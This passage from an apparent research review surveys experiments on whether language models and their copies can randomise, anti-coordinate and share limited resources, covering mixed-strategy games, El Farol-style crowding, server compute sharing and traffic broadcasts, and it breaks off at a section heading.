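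Reasoning first made Qwen3.8 worse at matching the stated probabilities. Its choice frequencies missed them by 18.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.1 when it answered immediately. A likely explanation is that sampling varies the wording of the reasoning but not its conclusion, so a model that has written that F is the likelier letter is unlikely to answer J.

Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, gave four models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a rule for choosing between two states at random. Every model returned the more probable state each time, and some calculated the probability correctly first. One model explained its choice by writing, "I have no random number generator here".

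Raising the temperature helped only a little. Foster varied it for the open-weight models when they answered immediately. Qwen3.8's average error fell from 17.6 points at a temperature of 0.25 to 9.1 at 1, but did not improve further at 1.25. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter at any setting up to 1.5, and a fifth of its replies were unusable at a temperature of 2.

Foster also let the models see their own earlier choices over ten decisions. With this history, five of the six models came close to the right share when the prompt asked for 50%, but they did so by alternating, switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while fair coins would produce an even split in about 12 of 48. In a crowding game, copies that start on the same side and then alternate would move together, so each copy would choose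 each side half the time while the whole group moved back and forth.

### Holding one half when the prize changes

A model may fail to play a mixed strategy because it can't carry out the probabilities or because it picks the wrong ones. To study the choice of probabilities, Foster used a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. With a base prize of $10, they receive:

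| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | Row 10k, Column 10 | Row 10, Column 20 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | Row 10, Column 20 | Row 20, Column 10 |

Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8, so Row's prize for Top and Left was $20, $40 or $80. In equilibrium, this prize has no effect on how often Row plays Top, because Row's probabilities have to leave Column indifferent and Column's payoffs don't depend on k. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects 10p + 20(1−p) from Left and 20p + 10(1−p) from Right, which are equal only at p = 1/2. Column also has to leave Row indifferent. If Column plays Left with probability q, this requires 10kq + 10(1−q) = 10q + 20(1−q), or q = 1/k.

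None of the reasoning models kept playing Top half the time as the prize grew. At k = 8, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Human players made the same mistake in an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, playing Top 96% of the time. This lowers Row's earnings against an opponent who expects it. As Column at k = 8, Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted that Row would go for the large prize and always played Right. If it faced a copy of itself, the copy playing Row would earn about $10 a round, compared with $18.75 in equilibrium.

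Most of the models got the theory right. In the sample of replies that Foster read in full, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always calculated the equilibrium correctly before choosing one action. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

### When an even split is only the order of the list

At k = 2 the two matching outcomes give Row the same payoff, and both players should choose each action half the time. The models almost always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did this in all 1,440 replies, and the three commercial models did it in at least 348 of 360. Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts, so in the pooled results every model played Top as Row in 49% or 50% of its replies.

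The behaviour of a population of copies therefore depends on which copies receive which list. If every copy gets the same list in every round, nearly all of them choose one side and stay there. If the order changes between rounds but is the same for every copy, they herd, moving between sides together. Two copies playing Row agreed in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. If both sides are equally popular over time, the correlation between two copies' choices is twice the agreement rate minus one, which here is 0.88 to 1.

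If each copy receives its own shuffled list, the group splits about evenly, because each shuffle acts as a private coin toss. This works only when the payoffs leave the model indifferent between the options; at k = 8, nearly every reply chose Top regardless of the order.

### A random-number tool

In another set of runs, Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, with no advice on how to use it. In the task with stated probabilities, the models used the tool almost every time and usually applied the obvious rule, such as choosing J if the number is below 1/3. Their average error fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, close to what sampling noise alone would produce.

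The tool helped less in the game, where the prompt didn't include an instruction to randomise. The next table shows how often two copies playing Row chose the same action. In equilibrium they would do so half the time.

| Model | Agreement at k = 2, no tool | With tool | Agreement at k = 8, no tool | With tool | Used the tool at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 49% | 90% | 52% | 98% |
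| GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 52% | 95% | 52% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% | 50% | 98% | 66% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 50% | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 50% | 99% | 61% | 55% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 100% | 50% | 94% | 50% | 92% |

Gemma 4 drew a number in almost every decision at k = 2 but in almost none at k = 8, where it treated Top as clearly better. Access to randomness therefore doesn't help much when a model treats one option as clearly better. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had studied the model's earlier replies could still earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium, compared with 16% to 56% more without the random-number tool. Against Haiku and Luna, the remaining gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

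Foster concludes that developers who know the right probabilities should state them and supply the tool. At the bar, 100 copies would then match the random benchmark, which is far better than all turning up but worse than following a rota.

Yang's earlier experiment in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) also separated the decision to randomise from the ability to do it. Two models each had seven horses of different speeds and raced one per round until they had used them all. Picking at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. In every round, Yang's program privately offered each model a random pick, which it could use or ignore. The stronger models tended to use it when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium, while the weaker ones kept to their own plans whatever the prompt. Against weak opponents, the stronger models sensibly stopped randomising and exploited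 those opponents' predictable play.

### Randomness from the prompt

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) try to get random choices without an outside tool by asking the model to write a long random string and then use it to decide. This could work because each character can vary a little, and a calculation on the whole string can combine those variations into one choice. But the model has to calculate the choice from the string, without picking an answer first.

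*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2026) lists several other prompts. One tells the model how biased its earlier answers were, and another provides 20 examples that match the target. A third tells it to think of a number between 0 and 1 and use that to select an option. This method worked with Foster's tool, but here the model has to invent the number, so it still has to randomise on its own.

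Results on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters suggest that simple remedies have a limited effect on sampling error. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that putting a random string in the prompt reduced the error by 7%. Asking the model to list the outcomes with their probabilities, then using a program to draw from that list, reduced it by 12%, and choosing the best temperature for each target reduced it by 19%. Larger models may gain more from the listing method. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) uses training instead.

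### Giving a different answer from a copy

Copies that only have to avoid each other don't need exact probabilities when there are many options. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* with 16 models and 301 people. Everyone answered 12 open questions, which asked for things like a city, a colour or a month. In the picking condition, any valid answer would do. In the coordination condition, two players earned a reward for giving the same answer, and in the divergence condition they earned it for giving different ones. People could win a dollar, while the models were only told of an unspecified reward. Players could not communicate.

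The agreement rate is the chance that two independent answers match. If a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, two copies with the same prompt agree with probability Σpᵢ².

| Pair | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity in the picking condition primary algorithmic monoculture, because nothing rewards it. They call the part that changes with incentives strategic algorithmic monoculture. The models showed both. They agreed more than people did in every condition, and their agreement rose when matching was rewarded and fell when differing was rewarded. Pairs of models that agreed often in the picking condition also tended to agree often in the divergence condition.

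The models differed widely. In the divergence condition, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed in 11% of cases, while two copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed in 93%, slightly more than when they were just picking. All 16 models, which date from 2025 or earlier, did worse than people. Newer models may do better, although Foster's results show that the difficulty with two options persists.

The models' written reasoning usually fit the task. In the divergence condition, most of it was about avoiding obvious answers and finding obscure ones. But copies that search for an obscure answer in the same way tend to find the same one. When asked for a month, the models chose September 30% of the time overall, compared with 8% for a uniform choice. Similarly, a bar fills up when everyone relies on the same forecast that it will be empty.

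### What brought agreement down

Pairing different models was among the most effective changes (8% in the table). Raising the temperature also reduced agreement between copies, but even at the highest settings people were better at differing. Higher temperatures made the models worse at coordination, so a developer can't choose one setting that suits both kinds of task.

Personas had a similar effect. When Ballestero and colleagues gave the copies the ages, occupations and other characteristics of 50 of the human participants, the copies agreed less often, though still more often than the humans did. Personas did not help different models diverge, perhaps because those models already differed in more important ways.

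Telling a model that it was playing against an identical copy reduced agreement in the divergence condition by only 2 percentage points, even though the models wrote more about randomising. A model can recognise that its copy will reason the same way and still have no way to act on this.

Another change split the task into two steps. Each model first listed 100 valid answers, or as many as existed, and was then told to pick one from its list at random. The models could easily produce long lists, so they weren't short of options. When both copies used this method, they agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the ordinary divergence condition. When only one copy used it and the other received the ordinary prompt, they agreed 4% of the time, the same rate as people. Giving the copies different instructions therefore reduced agreement more than giving both the list method.

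### A hiring example

Economic research on algorithmic monoculture mostly concerns decisions such as hiring. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers can make worse choices overall when they rely on the same algorithm. Ballestero and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which every applicant applies to the same two firms, which together have places for half of them. Half the applicants are highly productive.

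Each firm's AI agent can study either CVs or cover letters. Either source gives a score of 1 for a productive applicant or 0 for an unproductive one, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If both agents read CVs, they see the same score. If one reads CVs and the other reads letters, the noise is independent. The firms make offers to every applicant who scores above a cutoff, and an applicant with two offers is equally likely to prefer either firm.

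If both agents use the same source, both firms make offers to the same people. To fill all the places, half of all applicants must pass, so the cutoff is 0.5. A productive applicant passes if the noise is above −0.5, which happens 69% of the time, and an unproductive one passes 31% of the time. The workforce is therefore 69% productive, and each firm loses half the people it makes offers to.

If the agents use different sources, a productive applicant who is unlucky with one firm has a separate chance with the other. Let Φ(x) be the probability that the noise is below x. Applicants remain unemployed only if they fail both tests, so at cutoff t the unemployed share is Φ(t−1)² among productive applicants and Φ(t)² among unproductive ones. Since half of all applicants must remain unemployed, the two shares must add up to 1, which gives a cutoff of about 1.05. Then 27% of productive applicants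 remain unemployed instead of 31%, and the workforce is 73% productive. Each firm now makes offers to only 31% of applicants and loses a fifth of those applicants to its competitor.

Choosing a source is thus an anti-coordination game, even though neither source is better and no resource is overcrowded. Two agents get 69% if they always choose the same source and 73% if one is assigned to each. If each tossed a coin, they would differ half the time and average 71%.

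### Whether player numbers separate copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that it was playing a single round against a copy of itself. Each game had two to ten actions. Each copy saw the payoff table and stated a probability for every action, so it didn't have to make random draws. The researchers then calculated the expected payoff from these probabilities.

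A score of 0 matches a symmetric Nash equilibrium, +1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst. Several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5 on anti-coordination games. In the simplest such game, two copies each choose between two actions and receive a payoff of 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A score of −0.5 in this game means that the copies would differ only a quarter of the time, which happens if both put about 85% on the same action. Writing 50% for each action would have given them a score of 0.

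The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better. Both beat the Nash score in nearly all types of game, and Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination. Better randomisation alone could not achieve this, so something must have distinguished the copies. Two copies that receive identical prompts choose from the same probabilities, so with k actions they match at least 1/k of the time. In the simplest game, this limits them to a score of at most 0, because the symmetric equilibrium already reaches that minimum.

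If something broke the tie between the copies, it was most likely a player number. Sinishaw and colleagues write that they query the copies "as Players 1 and 2", but their discussion describes the copies as having no player index to break the tie. They don't give the wording of the prompts or report results without numbers, so it is unclear whether the copies saw their numbers. If they did, a simple convention would explain the high scores, such as Player 1 taking the first action and Player 2 the second. The payoff table could also have broken the tie if it showed each copy which player it was. Because the copies may have had a way to tell themselves apart, the scores are poor evidence that indistinguishable copies can avoid each other.

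Giving two copies of a model different labels helps only if the model uses the labels to divide the options. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies collect eight balls in ten steps. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. At a temperature of 0, the copies never completed the task, even when one was named Leader and the other Follower. They reached for the same ball, then changed their choices in the same way. Two agents choosing uniformly at random would need only about 5.7 steps on average.

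Yuan and colleagues then prompted each copy to work out whether the task required the copies to divide the targets between them or converge, and which part belonged to its role. This succeeded 99.6% of the time across three test settings, which included tasks where the copies had to converge. Asking each copy to predict the other's move and respond to it succeeded 71.1% of the time. When the copies had to choose different targets, they predicted each other's moves correctly only about 30% of the time.

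If robots have names, copies of a model can also resolve a conflict by agreeing on which robot wins, so they don't have to make different choices. In a follow-up, *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) simulated robots that sometimes wanted the same destination. Each robot's copy of the model was given all the distances and chose which robot should go there. For five of the seven models, the copies agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and for Gemma 4 12B they agreed in 99%. All the calls used a temperature of 0, which is a good setting when copies have to name the same winner but the worst one when identical copies have to differ.

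Most of these conflicts involved only two robots. In the earlier study, open-weight models also played congestion games in two teams totalling four to six agents. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 E4B scored about 0.5, but most of the others scored below the Nash score. With three actions, even those two scored slightly below it. Sinishaw and colleagues left out the commercial models because of the cost, so it is unknown whether those models' success with two players carries over to groups.

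### Randomising only where copies clash

Wang's main experiment placed 81 copies of a model on a triangular grid. Each copy took one of three roles and had to avoid sharing it with any of its six neighbours. It saw only its own role and its neighbours' roles. The copies had no names or memory and were given no rule for randomising, but they could roll a die whose weights they set themselves.

An agent can get stuck in this task. Suppose three of its neighbours hold one role, two hold another, and one holds the third, which the agent also holds. The agent has one conflict, and switching would give it two or three. Staying is best for the agent, but the conflict remains if its neighbour reasons the same way. Without the die, no model left this position. With the die, Claude Opus 5.5 left in 21 of 96 trials, and its average weights were 74% for staying, 26% for the role with two conflicts and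 0.3% for the role with three. When Wang asked for reasons in a separate set of trials, the reasons given for leaving always included that the neighbour faced the same situation and that a random choice could break the tie.

On the full grid, Claude Opus 5.5 removed all conflicts after 22 rounds from one starting arrangement and 34 from another. It then stopped rolling the die, so the solution stayed in place. The other three models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, almost never used the die to leave such positions and still had 17 to 22 conflicts after 40 rounds. These are single runs, but they match Wang's earlier measurements of individual agents.

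The die helped one model and slowed another when Wang had 12 agents travel in opposite directions along three lanes. Without it, GPT-6.2 Astra usually repeated its previous move when blocked, and about three of its 12 agents were stuck in an average round. With the die, the average fell below one and a half. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its move about half the time when blocked even without the die, and its agents sorted themselves into one-way lanes. With the die, they took longer to do so, finishing in round 76 instead of round 62 in one pair of runs and in round 72 instead of round 49 in the other.

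## Language models sharing a resource of fixed capacity

In a repeated game, agents can see how crowded a resource was in earlier rounds and adjust their demand. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave language models this opportunity, and overuse was common in all four. Many agents requested the resource too often, which was enough to cause overuse even if their choices were not correlated.

### A bar on a grid

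In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 agents on a 50 × 50 grid with a 10 × 10 bar in the middle. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and started with empty memories. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay put, send a message to other agents within five squares, and write a short note to itself for the next step. The bar was uncomfortable with 12 or more agents inside, which matches Arthur's 60% threshold. Only the agents inside learned whether it was comfortable. The prompt didn't include the threshold or a goal.

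Most of the agents went to the bar anyway, and in all ten runs attendance climbed to the threshold and then tended to settle slightly above it. Takata and colleagues call this satisficing, or accepting a result that is good enough. However, the prompt did not instruct the agents to keep the bar comfortable, so the result is weak evidence about whether they could.

Agents inside the bar reacted to crowding. They stayed put in 76.5% of their decisions when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Agents outside stayed put more often when the bar was crowded (81.2%) than when it was comfortable (39.0%), and Takata and colleagues conclude that they were waiting for space. But agents outside could learn about crowding only through messages. Crowding also came later in the runs, when many of the agents still outside may have already settled there.

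Attendance did not swing between full and empty, perhaps partly because the grid staggered arrivals. Agents who decide to enter at the same moment arrive at different times, because they start at different distances and move one square per step. Traffic in the routing models was also more stable when only some drivers revised their choice in each round.

When Takata and colleagues changed "bar" to "library" but kept the rules the same, the agents no longer gathered in groups before going in. In an extra run of the bar version with different starting positions, several groups discussed the crowding and left together, which made the bar comfortable for those who stayed. Agents that can talk may therefore be able to solve the problem, but the evidence is a single run.

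### The benchmark for three and four agents

The agents in Mori and Johnson's experiment had an explicit goal and no way to communicate. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve one or two of them. An agent scored +1 for requesting when demand stayed within capacity or for not requesting when demand exceeded capacity, and −1 otherwise. The prompt gave the number of agents, the capacity, the demand in the last five to ten rounds and the agent's own past results. Many prompts also included a sentence or two describing a personality, such as "You are cautious and prefer avoiding crowds." The 43 runs lasted between 30 and 100 rounds.

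The random benchmark's overload rate is 25.9% with three agents and one place, and 31.25% with four agents and two places. In the first game, each agent makes a request with probability 1/3. The chance of no requests is (2/3)³ = 8/27 and the chance of exactly one is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27, so the chance of an overload is 7/27. In the second game, each agent makes a request with probability 1/2, so all 16 combinations of choices are equally likely. Four of them contain three requests and one contains four, so the chance of an overload is 5/16.

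The language models did much worse than this with four agents and two places. The smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds, and the larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%.

Mori and Johnson also used the larger models to run games with one place and three agents that all had the same personality. They did not run these games with the smaller models. The last column, calculated from a diversity score they report, shows the typical size of the correlation between two agents' choices, ignoring its sign.

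| Agents | Overload | Typical size of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% | 0.09 |
| Fair coins (control) | 50% | 0.19 |
| Contrarian | 70% | 0.14 |
| Trend-following | 81% | 0.09 |
| Optimistic | 89% | 0.06 |

### Asking too often

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads mainly to similar reasoning, which they think makes agents request the resource at the same time. The table doesn't support this, since the optimists had the most overloads but the smallest correlations. Every group of language models also had smaller correlations than the coin-flippers, whose choices were independent, so correlations of this size could easily be due to chance.

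The overload rates are also evidence of excessive demand. With one place, an overload requires at least two requests, so an overload rate of 89% means an average of at least 2 × 0.89 = 1.78 requests per round. If average demand had equalled the capacity of one, at most half of the rounds could have been overloaded, however closely the agents' choices moved together. The contrarians, trend-followers and optimists all had overload rates above 50%.

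The same argument works for the larger models in the four-agent games. Each overload involves at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% means average demand was at least 2.175, above the capacity of two. Herding alone can't explain that rate. It could explain the smaller models' 53.8%, but four agents who each independently made a request 64% of the time would produce about the same rate.

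This looks more like constant crowding than herding, and Mori and Johnson warn that agents can behave almost identically even when the correlations between their choices are low. If it is constant crowding, adding private randomness to make choices less correlated would help little unless it also lowered the average request rate.

### What the payoffs reward

The random benchmark is hard for these agents to meet because their payoffs encourage them to make requests more often. An agent that leaves a place free for someone else scores −1.

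With four agents and two places, a request wins if at most one of the other three makes one, and holding back wins if all three do. If every agent makes requests with probability p, the two actions are equally good when

(1−p)³ + 3p(1−p)² = p³

which gives p ≈ 0.65. At this symmetric equilibrium, the resource is overloaded in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' 53.8% is close to that, so it is weak evidence of poor reasoning. There is even an equilibrium in which the same three agents make a request every round and always overload the resource. If one of them held back, the other two would fit, and the one that held back would still lose.

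This excuse doesn't apply to the optimists. If they made requests independently and equally often, their 89% overload rate implies a request rate of about 79%. An optimist would have won about 63% of the time by holding back and 4% of the time by making a request. They received feedback after every round and still kept making requests. The larger models in the four-agent games also made requests more often than in equilibrium. On the same assumptions, holding back would have won about 41% of the time and making a request about 17%.

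The wording of the personality prompts probably contributed. The optimists' prompt told them to expect that the bar wouldn't be too crowded. The trend-followers' prompt gave only one example of a trend, that low attendance would probably stay low. Contrarians were supposed to do the opposite of most people. Mori and Johnson suggest that contrarians went to the bar after crowded rounds because they expected others to stay away.

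The risk-averse agents' overload rate of 25% is statistically indistinguishable from the benchmark, but this doesn't show that they shared the resource well. Across all experiments, 58% of agents with this prompt fell into a group that made requests in only 20% of rounds on average. Agents in that group typically had a stretch of more than 70 rounds without obtaining the resource.

### The comparison of model sizes

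Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable models can make overload worse and suggest that smaller models may be safer. Their data can't establish this, as they partly acknowledge. The 43 runs varied the number of agents, capacity, model size, personality and method of randomisation at the same time, so the larger models may have received more of the prompts that encourage requests. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, make the same objection and add that the populations contained only three or four agents. The two groups of models also differ in age, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, more than a generation newer than Claude 3 Haiku. All six are now old, and newer models may behave differently.

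There is also an inconsistency in the reported figures. Mori and Johnson used a clustering algorithm to sort 154 agents into three groups by behaviour:

| Group | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Rounds with a request during an overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 74% |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | 21% |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% | 18% |

They report that 19 of the 20 larger-model agents in the four-agent experiments were in the Aggressive group. If those experiments had overloads in 72.5% of rounds, with at least three of the four agents making a request each time, the 20 agents must have averaged at least 54% in the last column. The 19 in the Aggressive group would then bring the average for its 42 members to at least 23%, even if the other members never took part in an overload, but the reported average is 20.6%. At least one of these figures is wrong, unless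 the 72.5% comes from a different set of runs.

Mori and Johnson defined the three groups afterwards, from games with different capacities. They call the groups tribes and compare them to the boys in *Lord of the Flies*, but the agents couldn't communicate or identify one another, so they had no way to form tribes.

In these experiments, telling the models the capacity and giving them up to 100 rounds of feedback was not enough to bring their demand down to it. Among the larger models, overload rates varied with a short personality prompt, from 25% to 89% in otherwise similar games.

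### Flipping the action or changing the temperature

Flipping the final action with probability 0.15 kept decisions more varied than temperature did, but Mori and Johnson didn't test raising the temperature. The runs with flipping used the models' default temperature, which was 1.0 for the GPT and Claude models, while the runs without flipping used only 0.7.

Flipping also has a drawback that matters when agents ask too often. It moves every request rate towards one half, whatever the capacity. An agent that would make a request with probability p now does so with probability

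0.15 + 0.7p

If three agents always want the only place, flipping each decision with 15% probability leaves each requesting it 85% of the time and lowers the overload rate only from 100% to 94%. If they instead requested it at the benchmark rate of 1/3, flipping would raise that rate to 38% and the overload rate from 25.9% to 32.8%.

Mori and Johnson suggest that this problem could be avoided if a language model set the probability of a request and an ordinary program made the random draw. This fits the results with stated probabilities in the previous section, where models did well once they had a random-number tool. The model would still have to choose a suitable probability, and the optimists' behaviour suggests it might not.

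### Seven small models and the capacity ratio

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, varied capacity more systematically. Seven agents competed for between one and six places, with the same scoring as in the experiments with Mori. The agents ran on six very small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with one model used twice. These models have 124 to 410 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Johnson chose them because devices such as cars and medical monitors could run them without an internet connection.

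The models in this experiment forecast demand but don't decide what to do. Each receives the recent demand as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigns a probability to each possible next digit. A separate program knows the capacity and adds up the probabilities of all the digits that don't exceed it. The total, x, is the forecast chance that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition, d, between 0 and 1, and the program makes a request on its behalf with probability

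dx + (1−d)(1−x)

An agent with d = 1 follows the forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five kinds of population:

| Population | How Johnson obtained the result |
|---|---|
| Identical agents | Calculated |
| Identical agents that learn | Calculated |
| Different models that all follow their forecasts | Simulated |
| Different models that learn | Simulated |
| Different models that learn and form tribes | Simulated |

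Learning changes an agent's disposition. In the last population, extra software groups agents with similar dispositions into tribes, and an agent leaves its tribe if its loyalty drops too low. Johnson notes that it is an open question whether agents would form such groups without it. Johnson repeated each 500-round simulation 20 times for every capacity.

With one to three places, the identical agents had the fewest overloads and the identical agents that learn had the most. With four or more places, the two populations of different models that learn did best, and their overloads fell almost to zero when places were plentiful. The curves for all five populations cross where capacity is about half the number of agents (C/N ≈ 0.5). Tribes reduced overload when capacity was scarce and increased it when it was plentiful. With 15 agents, they lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points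 at C/N = 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at C/N = 0.67.

Johnson concludes from this that if seven electric cars share two charging stations, they should all run "identical cheap firmware", but if they share five, the owners should invest in different models and learning.

### Identical agents without a language model

The advice about identical firmware is based on a population that contains no language models. Johnson calculated that population's overload rate by assuming that each agent independently makes a request with probability C/N, which is the random benchmark. This benchmark does well under scarcity because its average demand equals capacity and the agents' requests are uncorrelated, both of which Johnson assumed.

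Copies of a language model might have neither private randomness nor different inputs. If the firmware in each of seven cars draws a private random number and requests a charger with probability 2/7, overloads will occur in 32% of rounds. If the firmware instead feeds the same demand history to the same model and acts on the most likely answer, either all seven cars will request a charger or none will. Both designs are cheap and make the cars identical. Johnson didn't simulate a population of identical language models, so the experiment can't show whether using different models is better or worse than using copies.

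### Where the crossover comes from

Johnson attributes the crossover to the size of the tribes. The seven agents usually split into two opposing tribes of three, with one agent on its own. Once capacity reaches about four, either tribe fits within it. But a similar crossover appears without tribes if average demand stays near half the population. The following table gives exact overload rates for seven independent agents.

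| Places | Each makes a request with probability C/7 | Each makes a request with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The benchmark agents raise their demand as capacity grows, so their overload rate changes little. The agents that flip fair coins ignore capacity, so they overload the resource very often when capacity is scarce and very rarely when it is plentiful. Their overload rate is higher than the benchmark agents' at three places and lower at four.

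Johnson's design similarly pushes demand towards half the agents. The agents' starting dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they average 0.5. If all the models make the same forecast x, the average probability of a request is 0.5x + 0.5(1−x), which equals 0.5 whatever the forecast or the capacity. The models' forecasts differ, and learning changes the dispositions, but Johnson reports that demand in the tribal population stayed at around three or four requests even when there was room for more. When the resource had one place, that population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for agents that decide by flipping fair coins.

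The crossover is therefore better evidence about agents whose demand doesn't respond to capacity than about sophisticated agents in general. For such agents, C/N is useful to know before deployment. If each of seven cars asks for a charger half the time, overloads are rare with six chargers and almost constant with one. Near-zero overload isn't always a success, because three or four requests for six chargers leave two or three unused.

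Johnson also reports that some agents do very well when the system as a whole fails. With one place, agents in the tribal population that follow their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. The resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, so they can have won by using it in at most 8.5%. About nine-tenths or more of their wins therefore came from holding back while others overloaded the resource. Holding back in an overloaded round counts as a win in the game, but a car that does so hasn't charged its battery.

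### Five services on one server

A request can also vary in size. In one test from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five agents provided image, text, video, code and voice services from one server. The server had 20 teraflops of computing power per round (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second), and each agent could ask for between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the total requested, X, was 20 or less, each agent received what it had asked for. Otherwise, each received its request multiplied by (20/X)².

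This rule wastes capacity as well as rationing it. When the total request X exceeds 20 teraflops, the server delivers only 400/X teraflops in total. If all five agents ask for 8, the total request is 40 and each receives 2, so half of the server's capacity goes unused. If they all ask for 4, each receives 4.

The agents' incentives differ from those at the bar, where a customer who arrives when it is full regrets going. Here, an agent always gets at least as much by asking for more. If the other four ask for 4 each, a fifth agent that asks for 8 receives about 5.6 instead of 4. If the others ask for 8 each, it receives 2 by also asking for 8 and only about 1.2 by asking for 4. Agents that care only about their own computing power should therefore all ask for the maximum, although this leaves each with half of what it could have had. Similar reasoning doesn't have to be harmful in this game,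 because copies that all settled on 4 would share the server perfectly without symmetry breaking.

Huang and colleagues tried three prompts and ran each one three times for five rounds. The first prompt put the agent's own quality ahead of avoiding the penalty, the second reversed this order, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. After every round, the agents learned how much computing power they had received and how large the reduction was. The second and third prompts led to less waste than the first, but none eliminated it. Some agents consistently refused to reduce their requests and relied on others to do so.

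Self-interest explains the overuse under the first prompt but not under the second, which made avoiding the penalty the agents' main goal. They could have avoided it by each requesting 4 teraflops. Huang and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not enough and that such systems may need hard limits or stronger coordination. A server that capped every request at 4 teraflops would never exceed its capacity, regardless of the agents' prompts.

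## Language models given the same traffic forecast

When many drivers act on a traffic forecast, they change the traffic it describes. In *Route Decision Behaviour in a Commuting Scenario*, Klügl and Bazzan (2004) simulated this with 18 drivers and two unequal roads, as in Selten's experiment. Each driver announced a provisional choice, received a forecast based on everyone's announcements, and could then change roads. When all the drivers reacted to the forecast, an average of 9.1 took the main road, compared with 12 at equilibrium. The expected reward per driver was 7.40 when everyone reacted, 9.58 when nobody did, and 9.77 when a quarter did. Klügl and Bazzan also found that traffic was steadier when drivers tolerated slightly bad forecasts.

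A language model can read a forecast and consider how other readers will respond to it. Ezaki and colleagues tested what happens when every agent in a population does this.

### Fifty copies and four broadcasts

Their game has two identical roads. If n of the N commuters take a road, the trip takes

20 + 80n/N minutes

An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, while a road that carries everyone takes 100 minutes. The commuters were 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each agent's prompt contained the rules, its own roads and travel times from the last five days, a phrase about how much it minded delays, and the day's traffic broadcast. It also asked the agent to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information. After a random first day, the agents chose for 59 more. There were ten runs for each of four broadcasts:

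| Daily broadcast | Mean travel time (minutes) | Agents changing roads each day | Agents choosing the previous day's quieter road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% | 96% |
| Numbers: the previous day's time on each road | 71 | 66% | 69% |
| Tip: the name of the quieter road | 64 | 71% | 54% |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 7% | 4% |

The warning to the agents was one extra sentence: many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch, so the quieter road might become congested. For comparison, 50 commuters who each tossed a coin would average 60.8 minutes.

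Without a broadcast, the agents reacted to their own last trip. In one run, the agents split 29 to 21 on the second day. All 29 agents on the busier road then switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 on one road and 2 on the other. From then on, the crowd moved back and forth between the roads.

Broadcasting numbers reduced these swings among language models but had the opposite effect on simpler agents. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated learners that estimate each road's travel time and usually take the road with the lower estimate. These learners' trips averaged 61 minutes with no broadcast and 91 minutes with numbers, probably because the shared numbers made their estimates more alike.

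### How the warning defeats itself

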